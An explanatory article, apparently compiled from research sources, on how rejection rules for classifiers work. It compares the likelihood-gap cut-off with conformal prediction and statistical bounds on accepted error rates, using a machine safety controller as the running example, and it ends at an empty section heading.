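# Conformal rejection and the likelihood gap as ways to catch a classifier's errors

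## What is rejection, and how do the likelihood gap and conformal prediction decide it?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, for example a tissue sample to "benign" or "malignant". An ordinary classifier returns a class for every input, even when it is likely to be wrong. In the branch of machine learning called classification with a reject option, a rejection rule checks each prediction and either accepts or withholds it. Withholding a prediction is called rejection, and also abstention or selective classification. A rejected input is passed to a person or a slower method, or triggers a safe default action. The theory goes back to two papers on pattern recognition that C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a 2021 survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, attributes the revived interest in rejection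 to the many current uses of classifiers where mistakes have serious consequences.

One such place is the control of a machine that can get into trouble, such as a car under cruise control. The controller must continually check whether the machine could soon reach an unsafe state. No algorithm can settle this exactly for every machine. The algorithms in use are cautious, treating more states as reachable than are, and they are mostly too slow to run while the machine is moving. *Conformal Predictions for Hybrid System State Classification* (Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues, 2019) uses a small neural network that gives an approximate answer, "safe" or "unsafe", almost at once. A wrong "unsafe" causes a needless stop, while a wrong "safe" lets the machine continue towards an accident. Refusing to answer is about as bad as a needless stop, since the controller can treat the state as unsafe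 or slow down until one of the slower, cautious checks has finished. It is therefore better to refuse whenever the network is unreliable on a state that it would label "safe".

A rule that rejects every input lets no errors through, but it is useless. Three quantities measure this trade-off. Suppose a classifier gets 20 of 1,000 inputs wrong, and a rule rejects 50 inputs, including 18 of those 20. The rejection rate is the share of all inputs that the rule rejects, here 5 per cent. Missed errors are the wrong predictions that the rule accepts, here two. The accepted error rate, also known as selective risk, is the share of accepted predictions that are wrong, here 2 out of 950, or about 0.2 per cent. A stricter rule usually lowers the accepted error rate but raises the rejection rate, so it is hard to judge a rule by either rate alone.

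### Class likelihoods and the gap

A neural network classifier typically outputs a likelihood for each class. These likelihoods are non-negative and sum to one. They usually come from softmax, which raises e to the network's raw score for each class, then divides each result by the sum of the results for all classes. The classifier predicts the class with the highest likelihood. Papers often call this top likelihood the maximum softmax probability. The likelihood gap, or margin, is the top likelihood minus the second-highest one. The simplest rejection rule in this area rejects every input whose gap falls below a chosen cut-off.

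With two classes, the gap gives the same information as the top likelihood. If the top likelihood is p, the other is 1 − p, and the gap is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. A top likelihood of 0.60 gives a gap of 0.20, and 0.97 gives 0.94. The gap rises with the top likelihood, so both rank inputs in the same order, and any cut-off on the gap has an equivalent cut-off on the top likelihood.

With more than two classes, the top likelihood and the gap can rank inputs differently. Suppose one input has likelihoods 0.50, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.01, and another has 0.45, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.15. The second is more doubtful by its top likelihood, but the first is far more doubtful by its gap, which is 0.02 compared with 0.25 for the second. Which ranking is better depends on how accurate the likelihoods are as probabilities, and Chow's work settles the question for the ideal case.

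### Chow's rule

Suppose the true probability of each class were known for every input. Chow's rule, as stated by Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, rejects an input if its highest class probability is below a threshold T, and otherwise assigns it to the most probable class. One minus the highest class probability is the chance of an error, so the rule rejects the inputs most likely to be misclassified. This is optimal when only a fixed share of inputs may be rejected, because swapping any rejected input for an accepted one with a lower chance of error would raise the expected number of missed errors.

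Chow's threshold depends on the costs of errors and rejections. If a correct prediction has cost 0, an error has cost 1 and a rejection has cost c, then accepting an input with top probability p has an expected cost of 1 − p, so rejecting is better when p is below 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the two-class case with c = 0.2, where the rule predicts "positive" above a probability of 0.8, "negative" below 0.2, and rejects in between. This is equivalent to rejecting when the gap between the two true class probabilities is below 0.6. With two classes, c must be below 0.5 for rejection to be useful, because guessing at random has an expected cost of 0.5. In *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, published the same year as Chow's second paper, Hellman and Raviv (1970) gave the same two-class rule and noted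 that raising the threshold increases rejections and reduces errors.

Chow's rule also determines which of the two four-class inputs above to reject first, if their likelihoods are the true probabilities. The 0.45 input has a 55 per cent chance of error and the 0.50 input has a 50 per cent chance, so the 0.45 input should be rejected first. Ranking by the gap would reject the 0.50 input first. So with more than two classes, the gap can give a suboptimal order even when all the likelihoods it uses are correct.

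The machine's two kinds of error are not equally serious. *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides by Dietterich, handles such cases by giving each kind of error its own penalty and each class its own threshold. Suppose a wrong "safe" carries a penalty of 100, a wrong "unsafe" 5 and a refusal 1. If the controller knows the true probabilities, it should accept "safe" only when the probability of "unsafe" is below 1 per cent, but it can accept "unsafe" once the probability of "safe" is below 20 per cent. A single cut-off on the gap treats the two answers alike, so it will be too lax about "safe" or too strict about "unsafe", and probably some of each.

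### Why a network's likelihoods may not be probabilities

Chow's formula needs the true class probabilities, which nobody has in practice. The common workaround is to learn class probabilities from examples and put them into the formula as if they were exact, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls the plug-in rule. Softmax outputs are a tempting choice because they look like probabilities, but they can sum to one without matching how often each class occurs. Angelopoulos and Bates call them a heuristic notion of uncertainty in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2022), and warn that a network may have fitted its training data so closely that its outputs on new data mean little.

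How much this matters depends on whether the distortion changes the order of the inputs. Suppose a network's top likelihood is always too high, 0.99 where the truth is 0.90 and 0.90 where the truth is 0.75, but the inputs stay in the right order. Chow's threshold is then too low, and raising it fully corrects the problem. Hendrickx and colleagues note that confidence measures in general often only need to rank the examples accurately.

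A distortion that changes the order of the probabilities is worse. Suppose the network overstates one class and understates the other, so that an input of the first class with a true top probability of 0.75 gets 0.85, and an input of the second class with a true top probability of 0.85 gets 0.75. No single threshold can accept the second input and reject the first. Fumera and colleagues illustrate this with two overlapping bell curves, with most of the estimation errors in the overlap, where the rejection decisions also fall. They propose a separate threshold for each predicted class, higher for the class the network overstates.

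Fumera and colleagues tested separate thresholds on satellite-style optical and radar images of farmland near Feltwell in England, with 5,820 test pixels from five classes such as sugar beet and bare soil. Separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than one threshold across rejection rates up to 20 per cent, for both a nearest-neighbour classifier and a small neural network. But the comparison overstates the benefit, because they chose the thresholds on the same test pixels they used to measure accuracy, and five adjustable numbers will fit a given set of pixels better than one. The argument from the bell curves still holds, since it does not depend on the experiment.

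### Ambiguity and novelty

The inputs discussed so far sit between classes, and Hendrickx and colleagues call rejecting them ambiguity rejection. An input may be ambiguous because the classes overlap. For example, two machine states with identical sensor readings can have different futures if the sensors leave out something important. An input may also be ambiguous because the model is too simple for the boundary, as when a straight line has to separate two classes that meet along a curve. More data of the same kind will not fix either problem.

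Novelty rejection is for inputs unlike anything in the training data. Such inputs can come from a broken sensor, an attacker who constructs them, or chance, since no training set contains every situation. They can also come from drift, a change in the data after someone has set the rejection rule. A worn brake or a new type of road surface could cause drift.

The likelihood gap suits ambiguity much better than novelty. A standard network learns where the boundary between its classes runs but not how common each kind of input is, so Hendrickx and colleagues count such models as suited to ambiguity rejection only. A state far from all the training data can lie a long way to one side of the boundary and receive likelihoods of 0.999 and 0.001. The gap is then nearly as large as it can be, even though the training data provides no evidence about that input. A two-class output also cannot represent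 "neither", because the likelihoods have to sum to one. If a novel input does produce 0.5 and 0.5, the rule will reject it, but the output won't show whether the cause was ambiguity or novelty.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer developed from the late 1990s, starts from the same untrustworthy likelihoods and handles them differently. It compares the likelihoods for a new input with the likelihoods that the network gave to examples whose answers are known. The original version retrains the model for every new input. Most users prefer the cheaper split version, also called inductive, which trains once. As a rejection rule it works like this:

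1. Divide the labelled examples into a training set and a calibration set, and train the network on the training set alone.
2. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that says how badly a label fits an input according to the model, with higher meaning worse. A common choice is one minus the likelihood of the label.
3. Compute the score of every calibration example with its true label. A confident correct prediction scores near 0 and a confident mistake near 1.
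4. For a new input, try out each possible label in turn. Compute the score that the input would have with that label.
5. Turn each score into a conformal p-value. With n calibration examples, count those whose scores are at least as high as the new one, add one for the new input itself, and divide by n + 1.
6. Choose a significance level ε, and put every label whose p-value exceeds ε into the prediction set.
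7. Accept the network's prediction if the set holds exactly one label. Reject the input if the set holds none or several.

The p-value is that of an ordinary statistical test. The hypothesis is that the tentative label is the true one. If it is, the new example belongs with the calibration examples and its score should land anywhere among theirs with equal chance. A score higher than nearly all of them is then a rare event, and the procedure drops the label. This reasoning needs exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the calibration and test examples would leave their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy it, and drift breaks it. Under exchangeability the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε, a promise about all the sets together and not about the accepted ones alone. That probability is called coverage. (Papers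 on rejection use the same word for the share of inputs that a classifier answers, which causes a good deal of confusion.)

The guarantee holds for any score, even random noise. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that with a useless score, the sets still contain the true label often enough, but only because they hold a large random sample of the labels. How useful the sets are depends on how well the score ranks inputs by the size of the model's error.

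The calibration set in these steps pools all the classes. This can be a problem if the machine's unsafe states are rare, because the score for the label "unsafe" is then compared mostly with the scores of safe examples. Class-conditional calibration, also called Mondrian, computes each label's p-value only from the calibration examples of that class.

### Confidence and credibility

A user can look at the p-values directly instead of fixing ε beforehand. Confidence is one minus the second-highest p-value, so it is high when every alternative to the predicted label fits badly. Credibility is the highest p-value, and it is low when even the best label fits worse than the true labels of almost all calibration examples. As ε grows from zero, the prediction set shrinks to one label when ε reaches the second-highest p-value and becomes empty when ε reaches the highest. The rule therefore accepts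 an input exactly when ε is at least one minus the confidence and below the credibility.

Bortolussi and colleagues informally describe confidence as the probability that the prediction is correct, but the p-value behind it measures only how unusual the runner-up label would be if that label were true.

### A worked example

Suppose the machine's network has 19 calibration examples, each scored as one minus the likelihood the network gave the true label. In ascending order, the scores are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.70 and 0.90. The network put nearly all the likelihood on the right answer for most examples, but it predicted the wrong class for the two with scores of 0.70 and 0.90.

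Suppose a new state has likelihoods of 0.97 for "safe" and 0.03 for "unsafe". With the label "safe", its score is 0.03. Fifteen calibration scores are at least that high, and the new input makes sixteen, so the p-value is 16/20 = 0.80. With the label "unsafe", its score is 0.97. No calibration score is that high, so only the new input counts and the p-value is 1/20 = 0.05. Another state has likelihoods of 0.60 for "safe" and 0.40 for "unsafe", so its scores are 0.40 for "safe" and 0.60 for "unsafe". Three calibration scores are at least 0.40 and two are at least 0.60, which gives p-values of 4/20 = 0.20 for "safe" and 3/20 = 0.15 for "unsafe".

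| | Likelihoods 0.97 and 0.03 | Likelihoods 0.60 and 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood gap | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| p-value of "safe" | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| p-value of "unsafe" | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Confidence | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Credibility | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Prediction set at ε = 0.10 | "safe" | "safe" and "unsafe" |
| Decision at ε = 0.10 | accept | reject |

At ε = 0.10, the rule accepts "safe" for the 0.97 state because the p-value of "unsafe" is too low for that label to enter the prediction set. For the 0.60 state, both labels enter the set, so the rule rejects. That state's confidence of 0.85 is not the probability that "safe" is right, which would be 60 per cent if the likelihoods were accurate.

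Angelopoulos and Bates get the same sets without computing p-values. They sort the calibration scores, take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, and include every label whose score is no higher. With 19 scores and ε = 0.10, they take the 18th score, which is 0.70, so the set includes every label with a likelihood of at least 0.30. To handle ties when computing p-values, Bortolussi and colleagues multiply the number of scores equal to the new input's, including its own, by a random fraction. The p-value of "safe" for the 0.97 state would then be between 0.65 and 0.80, and the decision at ε = 0.10 would stay the same.

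The choice of ε strongly affects which states the rule rejects. With 19 calibration examples, no p-value can be lower than 1/20, so for any ε below 0.05 every set contains both labels and the rule rejects every state. At ε = 0.15 the rule accepts the 0.60 state because its set contains only "safe". At ε = 0.20 that set is empty, so the rule rejects the state again.

*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) treats a two-label set as ambiguity rejection and an empty set as novelty rejection, so that conformal prediction combines two rejection rules. This interpretation does not hold up well when the score is one minus the likelihood. The 0.60 state is rejected as ambiguous at ε = 0.10 and as novel at ε = 0.20, although the state itself has not changed. And a truly strange state with likelihoods of 0.999 and 0.001 would have a score of 0.001 for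 its predicted label. All 19 calibration scores are higher, so its credibility would be 20/20, the maximum. Conformal prediction can only detect strangeness that the score reflects, and this score reflects only the network's output.

### Ranking and cut-off

In this example, any gap cut-off above 0.20 and up to 0.94 would have led to the same two decisions as ε = 0.10. A user can also choose that cut-off on held-out examples by finding the lowest value above which enough of the predictions are correct, as Dietterich does for the top likelihood. The likelihood gap can therefore use a calibration set too. Hendrickx and colleagues name two free choices in any rejection rule that relies on the classifier's own output: the measure of confidence, and the point below which confidence counts as low. The likelihood gap is only a measure of confidence, so someone still has to find a cut-off, whereas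 conformal rejection provides both a measure and a way to set the cut-off.

Any comparison between the likelihood gap and conformal rejection has to separate how each rule ranks inputs by doubt from where it places the cut-off. In an unpublished test on handwritten digits, Dietterich used a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Conformal rejection with ε = 0.001 produced sets that held the true digit 99.97 per cent of the time, and rejected 72 per cent of the test digits. A cut-off of 0.87 on the top likelihood rejected 33.4 per cent and classified the rest correctly with a probability of 99.87 per cent. Dietterich concluded that conformal prediction, in his experience, "is not good for Rejection", though he wanted more experiments. But the 99.97 per cent describes sets, many of which contain several digits, while the 99.87 per cent describes single answers, and the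 conformal rule rejected more than twice as many digits. These figures don't show whether the conformal rule ranked the digits less accurately or ranked them in much the same order and used a stricter cut-off.

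## What does a calibration set guarantee about the predictions that are accepted?

The conformal guarantee is about the error rate across all prediction sets, including those of rejected inputs, but a controller acts only on accepted predictions. The controller's safety therefore depends on the error rate among accepted predictions, which can be far above or far below ε.

Prediction sets can have the guaranteed 95 per cent coverage even when half of the accepted predictions are wrong. Suppose there are two classes and the nonconformity score is random noise. At ε = 0.05, each label independently enters the set with probability 0.95, whether or not it is the true one. Both labels enter 90.25 per cent of the time, exactly one enters 9.5 per cent of the time, and neither enters 0.25 per cent of the time. A prediction is accepted when exactly one label enters, and that label is wrong half the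 time.

### The error rate of one-label sets

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues derive the accepted error rate for two classes in a few lines. A two-label set always contains the true label and an empty set never does. Every miss is therefore either an empty set or a wrong one-label set:

ε = P(empty) + P(wrong, given one label) × P(one label)

The rule accepts exactly the one-label sets, so rearranging gives:

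accepted error rate = (ε − P(empty)) / P(one label)

The formula is exact if the sets miss the true label at a rate of exactly ε, which requires random tie-breaking. If they miss less often, the formula gives an upper limit.

The table shows the formula's results for 10,000 inputs to each of two classifiers, a mediocre one at ε = 0.01 and a much more accurate one at ε = 0.05.

| | Mediocre classifier, ε = 0.01 | Accurate classifier, ε = 0.05 |
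|---|---|---|
| Two-label sets | 2,000 | 0 |
| Empty sets | 0 | 450 |
| One-label sets | 8,000 | 9,550 |
| Sets that miss the true label | 100 | 500 |
| Wrong one-label sets | 100 | 50 |
| Rejection rate | 20% | 4.5% |
| Accepted error rate | 1.25% | about 0.5% |

The accurate classifier has the lower accepted error rate even though its ε is five times as high. Of its 500 misses, 450 are empty sets, which the rule rejects. The mediocre classifier has no empty sets, so all its misses are accepted errors, and it accepts only 8,000 predictions. ε therefore understates the accepted error rate of the mediocre classifier and greatly overstates that of the accurate one.

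A user can apply the formula without knowing any true labels, by counting empty and one-label sets. If n new inputs give e empty sets and s one-label sets, the estimated error rate among the one-label sets is (nε − e)/s. But this estimate is noisy when e is close to nε. With 1,000 inputs to the accurate classifier, the number of empty sets would vary by chance from about 32 to 58, and the estimate from 1.9 per cent to below zero.

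Conformal rejection also cannot reach every rejection rate. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues tested it on a dataset of 1,055 examples, with a score based on the distance to the nearest example with the same label. Whatever the value of ε, at most about 40 per cent of the prediction sets contained exactly one label, so the rule always rejected at least about 60 per cent of the inputs. Two values of ε could also give the same rejection rate but different error rates, and the smaller ε is then better. A cut-off on the likelihood gap can reach any rejection rate, except when several inputs have the same gap.

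With more than two classes, a prediction set can contain several labels and still leave out the true one. Some errors then occur on inputs that are rejected because their sets contain several labels, so the formula gives only an upper limit on the error rate among accepted predictions. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues suggest splitting such a problem into two-class problems, each with one class against all the others. *Multi-class Classification with Reject Option and Performance Guarantees using Conformal Prediction* (García-Galindo, López-De-Castro and Armañanzas, 2024) presents a method that estimates the error rate with more than two classes.

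### What changes with one fixed calibration set

Linusson and co-authors had already published the formula in 2016, and Bortolussi and colleagues used it in their 2019 work on unsafe machine states. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues object that both applied it to split conformal prediction with one fixed calibration set, where it is approximately right only if the calibration set is large. They prove it for a different setting, in which the user learns the true label after every prediction and adds the example to the comparison data. They also count a 2018 paper by Linusson's group and *Confidence Classifiers with Guaranteed Accuracy or Precision* (2023) among the works with incorrect error rates, but they do not go through the errors one by one. Löfström and Johansson, two of Hallberg Szabadváry's co-authors, also co-wrote the 2016, 2018 and 2023 papers, so they are partly correcting their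 own work.

The coverage guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a user might have drawn, but a user has only one. Suppose the cut-off is the tenth-highest of 1,000 calibration scores. If those scores happen to be unusually low, the cut-off will be too low, and more than 1 per cent of future true labels will score above it for as long as the user keeps that calibration set.

If scores have no ties, the coverage from a randomly drawn calibration set exactly follows a beta distribution, a standard distribution for numbers between 0 and 1. Its parameters are n + 1 − l and l, where n is the number of calibration examples and l is (n + 1)ε rounded down. The table below gives the range that contains the true miss rate for 95 per cent of calibration sets.

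| Calibration examples | Miss rate at ε = 0.10 | Miss rate at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9% to 16.4% | 0.03% to 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 8.2% to 11.9% | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 9.4% to 10.6% | 0.8% to 1.2% |

Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes. That looks reasonable at ε = 0.10, but at ε = 0.01 it leaves a more than threefold range in the miss rate. These figures also assume an unlimited number of test inputs. Boman (2026) points out in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* that a finite test set adds more random variation, so the miss rate users observe will vary more.

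The variation matters most when many of the misses are empty sets. With 1,000 calibration examples and ε = 0.05, the true miss rate is at most about 6.2 per cent for 95 per cent of calibration sets. If 4.5 per cent of the sets are empty and the rest hold one label, the error rate among accepted predictions could be (6.2 − 4.5)/95.5, or about 1.8 per cent, which is more than three times the 0.5 per cent in the earlier table. For the mediocre classifier, the rate could rise from 1.25 per cent to about 2 per cent.

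One remedy is to build the sets at a lower significance level than the target. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, shows that subtracting √(ln(1/δ)/2n) from the target is enough, where n is the number of calibration examples and δ is the accepted chance of an unlucky calibration set. This correction is simple but needs many calibration examples. For a target of 1 per cent and δ = 0.05, the lowered level is above zero only with more than about 15,000. Vovk also gives an exact version based on the binomial distribution, the distribution of the number of failures in a fixed number of independent trials. For the same target and δ, it allows a level of just under 0.6 per cent with 1,000 examples.

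Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues use the simple version. Their bound on the accepted error rate keeps the same form, with the shares of empty and one-label sets measured at the lowered level. The published formula mistakenly puts the lowered level in the numerator. Their derivation supports only the original target there, and using the lowered level would make the bound look better than it is.

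### When one class is the dangerous one

Suppose 5 per cent of the machine's states are unsafe and the user sets ε = 0.01 with a pooled calibration set. Among 10,000 states, 500 are unsafe, and the guarantee allows 100 misses. All 100 could be unsafe states whose prediction set contains only "safe". The machine would then keep running in 20 per cent of its unsafe states, and coverage would still be 99 per cent. This is an extreme case, but a network trained on few unsafe states may well do worst on them.

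Class-conditional calibration rules this out by computing separate p-values for each class. Vovk proves that it keeps the miss rate within each class at or below ε, again on average over calibration sets. The rule can accept "safe" for an unsafe state only if the prediction set misses "unsafe". So at ε = 0.01 it accepts, on average, at most 1 per cent of the unsafe states as "safe", or 5 of the 500.

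This limits the share of unsafe states that are accepted as "safe", not the share of accepted "safe" predictions that are wrong. To calculate the second from the first, a user needs to know how common unsafe states are. If the rule accepts "safe" for 8,000 of the 10,000 states and 5 of those predictions are wrong, the error rate among them is about 0.06 per cent. If unsafe states became ten times as common, the 1 per cent limit would still hold within the unsafe class, but the 0.06 per cent figure would not.

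The two classes can also have different significance levels. Vovk's example is a spam filter, where losing a real email usually does more harm than letting spam through. For the machine, a user might choose 0.001 for "unsafe" and 0.05 for "safe", so that the "unsafe" label stays in the set unless the evidence against it is very strong. Unequal penalties in Chow's framework similarly lead to separate thresholds.

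The rule now needs more unsafe calibration examples, because the lowest possible p-value of "unsafe" depends on their number alone. A level of 0.01 needs at least 99 of them, and a level of 0.001 needs at least 999. With fewer, the rule never accepts "safe". Even with 100 unsafe examples, the true miss rate among unsafe states could be as high as 3.6 per cent, by the table above.

### Why no method can vouch for a single input

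The guarantee does not apply to each particular input. Vovk gives the example of a set predictor that is wrong for 5 per cent of people overall, but for 10 per cent of men and no women. Calibrating men and women separately would fix this, and the same approach works for any groups that the user can identify beforehand, such as ranges of speed for a car. But the error rate could still differ between old and young men, or between fast driving on wet and dry roads.

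Prediction sets become useless if coverage must be guaranteed for every individual input. Vovk proves that if a method guarantees coverage of 1 − ε at each input, whatever the distribution of the data, then at almost every input that has no chance of recurring exactly, it must include each label with probability at least 1 − ε. With two classes and ε = 0.01, the set contains both labels at least 98 per cent of the time, so the rule rejects at least 98 per cent of such inputs. This happens because the calibration set contains no other example of exactly the same input, so the input's label could be anything without changing the data the user has seen.

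The result does not apply to inputs that recur exactly, because a user can collect examples of them. It also does not apply if the user makes assumptions about the data, for example that the outcome is a linear function of the measurements plus normally distributed noise. Without repeated inputs or such assumptions, a user can only assign an accepted prediction the error rate of the group it belongs to. This holds for both the likelihood gap and conformal prediction.

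A user can check how the errors are spread. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend measuring coverage separately for sets of each size on labelled validation data. For one-label sets, this measures the accuracy of the accepted predictions, which the conformal method does not guarantee.

### A guarantee for the likelihood gap

The likelihood gap can have a guarantee too, and for the accepted error rate itself. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, use a bound that works for any measure of confidence. For the gap, with a cut-off that the user has fixed beforehand, it works like this:

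1. Run the classifier on the calibration examples and keep those whose gap is at or above the cut-off. Call their number m.
2. Count how many of these m accepted predictions are wrong. Call this k.
3. Find the highest error rate at which k or fewer errors in m predictions would still have a probability of at least δ. This rate is the bound.

If the calibration examples are independent draws from the same source as future inputs, each accepted prediction has the same unknown probability of being wrong, so the number of errors among them follows a binomial distribution. The upper bound on this probability will be too low for at most a fraction δ of calibration sets, so δ = 0.05 gives 95 per cent confidence. Geifman and El-Yaniv note that no tighter numerical bound is possible in this setting. Like the conformal guarantee, the bound can fail if future inputs drift away from the calibration data.

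If the true error rate among accepted predictions is r, the probability of no errors in m accepted predictions is (1 − r) to the power m. For r = 0.001, this falls below 0.05 at m = 2,995. So if about 3,000 accepted calibration examples contain no errors, the accepted error rate is at most 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. With one error, the same bound requires about 4,700 accepted examples, and with five errors it requires about 10,500. Rejected examples don't count, so a rule that rejects half of all inputs needs twice as many labelled examples as one that rejects none.

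A user who is worried about one class can apply the bound to that class alone. To show that at most 0.1 per cent of accepted "safe" predictions are wrong, the user needs about 3,000 such predictions without an error. To show that the rule accepts at most 0.1 per cent of unsafe states as "safe", the user needs about 3,000 unsafe examples, none of them accepted as "safe". If 5 per cent of states are unsafe, the user would have to label about 60,000 states to find that many.

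Conformal prediction is not the only method that gives a statistical guarantee. Vovk remarks that the conformal guarantee for a fixed calibration set is very similar to the usual bound from held-out data, and both use the same binomial calculation. The main difference is that in conformal prediction the user fixes the share of misses and the calibration scores determine the cut-off, while with the binomial bound the user fixes the cut-off and counts the errors. Vovk adds that several researchers have found the held-out bound surprisingly hard to improve on.

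### Trying many cut-offs

In practice, the user doesn't know a good cut-off beforehand and will want to try many on the same calibration set. The simple bound is then no longer guaranteed to hold for the cut-off they choose. Each cut-off has up to a 5 per cent chance of looking better than it is, and a user who picks the best-looking of 1,000 may well pick one that does.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides δ by the number of cut-offs. With 1,000 cut-offs and δ = 0.05, each is tested at 0.00005. A bound of 0.1 per cent then requires about 9,900 accepted examples with no errors, compared with 3,000 for a single cut-off. Geifman and El-Yaniv reduce this number by trying fewer cut-offs. Their algorithm sorts the calibration examples by confidence and repeatedly halves the range it searches, so it tries 13 cut-offs for 5,000 examples. Dividing δ by 13 instead of 1,000 lowers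 the requirement to about 5,600 accepted examples.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes fixed sequence testing, which avoids the division. The user tests the cut-offs from strictest to loosest, each at the full δ, and stops at the first one whose bound exceeds the target. The user must choose this order without looking at the calibration data. Any cut-off that passed before the stop is safe to use. The procedure can let through a cut-off that is too loose only if it wrongly passes the first such cut-off it reaches, and the chance of that is at most δ. In the paper's experiments, this method was much more effective than Bonferroni's correction.

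If the procedure starts at a very strict cut-off, few examples remain and the bound is high even without errors. In a test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Angelopoulos and colleagues skipped cut-offs that accepted fewer than 25 calibration examples. That was enough for their target of 15 per cent error at 90 per cent confidence, since 25 accepted examples without an error give a bound of 8.8 per cent. With a target of 0.1 per cent, starting there would make the procedure stop at once and certify nothing, so the user would have to start at a cut-off that accepts at least 3,000 examples.

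Geifman and El-Yaniv tested their method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, using a network that labelled 93.5 per cent of them correctly. They measured confidence by the top likelihood, set the cut-offs on about 5,000 images and tested them on about 5,000 others. For a target of 1 per cent error, the rule accepted 78.6 per cent of the test images, and the network mislabelled 0.92 per cent of those. The error rate among accepted test images stayed within the target for all six targets they tried, from 1 to 6 per cent.

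The method is sound, but the published bounds are probably too tight for the paper's stated confidence of 99.9 per cent. For the 1 per cent target, the bound is 0.99 per cent. The rule accepted about 3,900 of the calibration images, and the classifier got about 31 of them wrong, an error rate of 0.79 per cent. If the true error rate were 0.99 per cent, there would be 31 or fewer errors about 12 per cent of the time, but at the stated confidence this should happen less than 0.1 per cent of the time. For the same counts, Geifman and El-Yaniv's own formula gives a bound of about 1.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent with the correction for 13 cut-offs.

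### Selective risk control since 2025

Recent work has brought conformal methods closer to controlling the error rate on accepted inputs. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses one stage to select the inputs to accept and another to build their prediction sets, with guarantees that apply only to the accepted inputs. Because acceptance does not depend on the size of the set, an accepted input can still have several possible labels. This may suit a doctor choosing between tests better than a controller that requires a single answer.

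*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) works with a batch of new inputs. One of its proofs connects its approach to the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to select many findings at once while limiting the expected share of false ones. The proof estimates the error rate at a given cut-off by counting the errors among accepted calibration examples, adding one as if a new input were also an error, dividing by the number of accepted new inputs, and adjusting for the sizes of the calibration set and the batch. For example, with 1,000 calibration examples and 500 new inputs, a cut-off that accepts 400 of the new inputs and 7 calibration errors gives an estimate of 8/400 × 500/1,001, or about 1 per cent.

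By this estimate, about 1,000 accepted calibration examples without an error are enough for an error rate of 0.1 per cent, compared with 3,000 for the binomial bound. Benjamini–Hochberg requires fewer examples because its guarantee is weaker. It limits the error rate on average over calibration sets, while the binomial bound holds for 95 per cent of them. The binomial bound seems the better choice for a machine that will run for years on one calibration set.

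A rule can also satisfy a bound on errors by rejecting nearly everything. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) therefore aims to jointly bound the accepted error rate, the share of inputs accepted and the usefulness of the deployed system. The bounds are meant to hold when users choose a pair of thresholds from a grid after seeing the calibration data. The paper reports that none of the earlier methods it reviews covers all three quantities in that situation.

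## When do the two methods reject the same inputs?

With two classes, for every significance level ε in the usual form of conformal rejection, there is a minimum likelihood gap that rejects exactly the same inputs. This holds when the calibration set pools both classes, the nonconformity score is one minus the likelihood, and the user does not break ties at random. The proof uses only the definitions, so it applies to any network and any data, even data that have drifted.

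### Two classes

If the gap between the two likelihoods is g, then because they sum to one, they are (1 + g)/2 for the predicted label and (1 − g)/2 for the other. The labels' nonconformity scores are (1 − g)/2 and (1 + g)/2, respectively. Once the calibration set is fixed, each p-value depends only on the new input's score for that label, so g determines both p-values. Two inputs with the same gap therefore get the same confidence, credibility and decision.

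A label enters the prediction set if its score is at most the calibration quantile q, which is the calibration score at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. The predicted label therefore enters when g ≥ 1 − 2q, and the other label when g ≤ 2q − 1.

If q is 0.5 or more, the predicted label always enters the set. The set holds only that label when g is above 2q − 1; otherwise both labels enter and the rule rejects the input. If q is below 0.5, the other label never enters. The set holds only the predicted label when g is at least 1 − 2q; otherwise the set is empty and the rule rejects the input. The cut-off for g is |2q − 1| in both cases, but the rule rejects an input exactly at the cut-off in the first case and accepts it in the second.

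For the 19 calibration scores of the machine's network, this gives:

| ε | q | Accept if the gap is | Prediction set of a rejected state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 | above 0.80 | both labels |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | above 0.40 | both labels |
| 0.15 | 0.45 | at least 0.10 | empty |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | at least 0.40 | empty |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | at least 0.60 | empty |

The state with likelihoods of 0.60 and 0.40 has a gap of 0.20, so among these levels the rule accepts it only at ε = 0.15. Apart from states with a gap of exactly 0.40, the rule rejects the same states at ε = 0.10 and ε = 0.20.

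Confidence and credibility never fall as the gap grows, so requiring a minimum of each is equivalent to requiring a minimum gap. If anything, the p-values rank inputs slightly less well than the gap does. They can take only n + 1 values, so inputs whose scores fall between the same two neighbouring calibration scores tie.

### Why the switch comes near the network's own error rate

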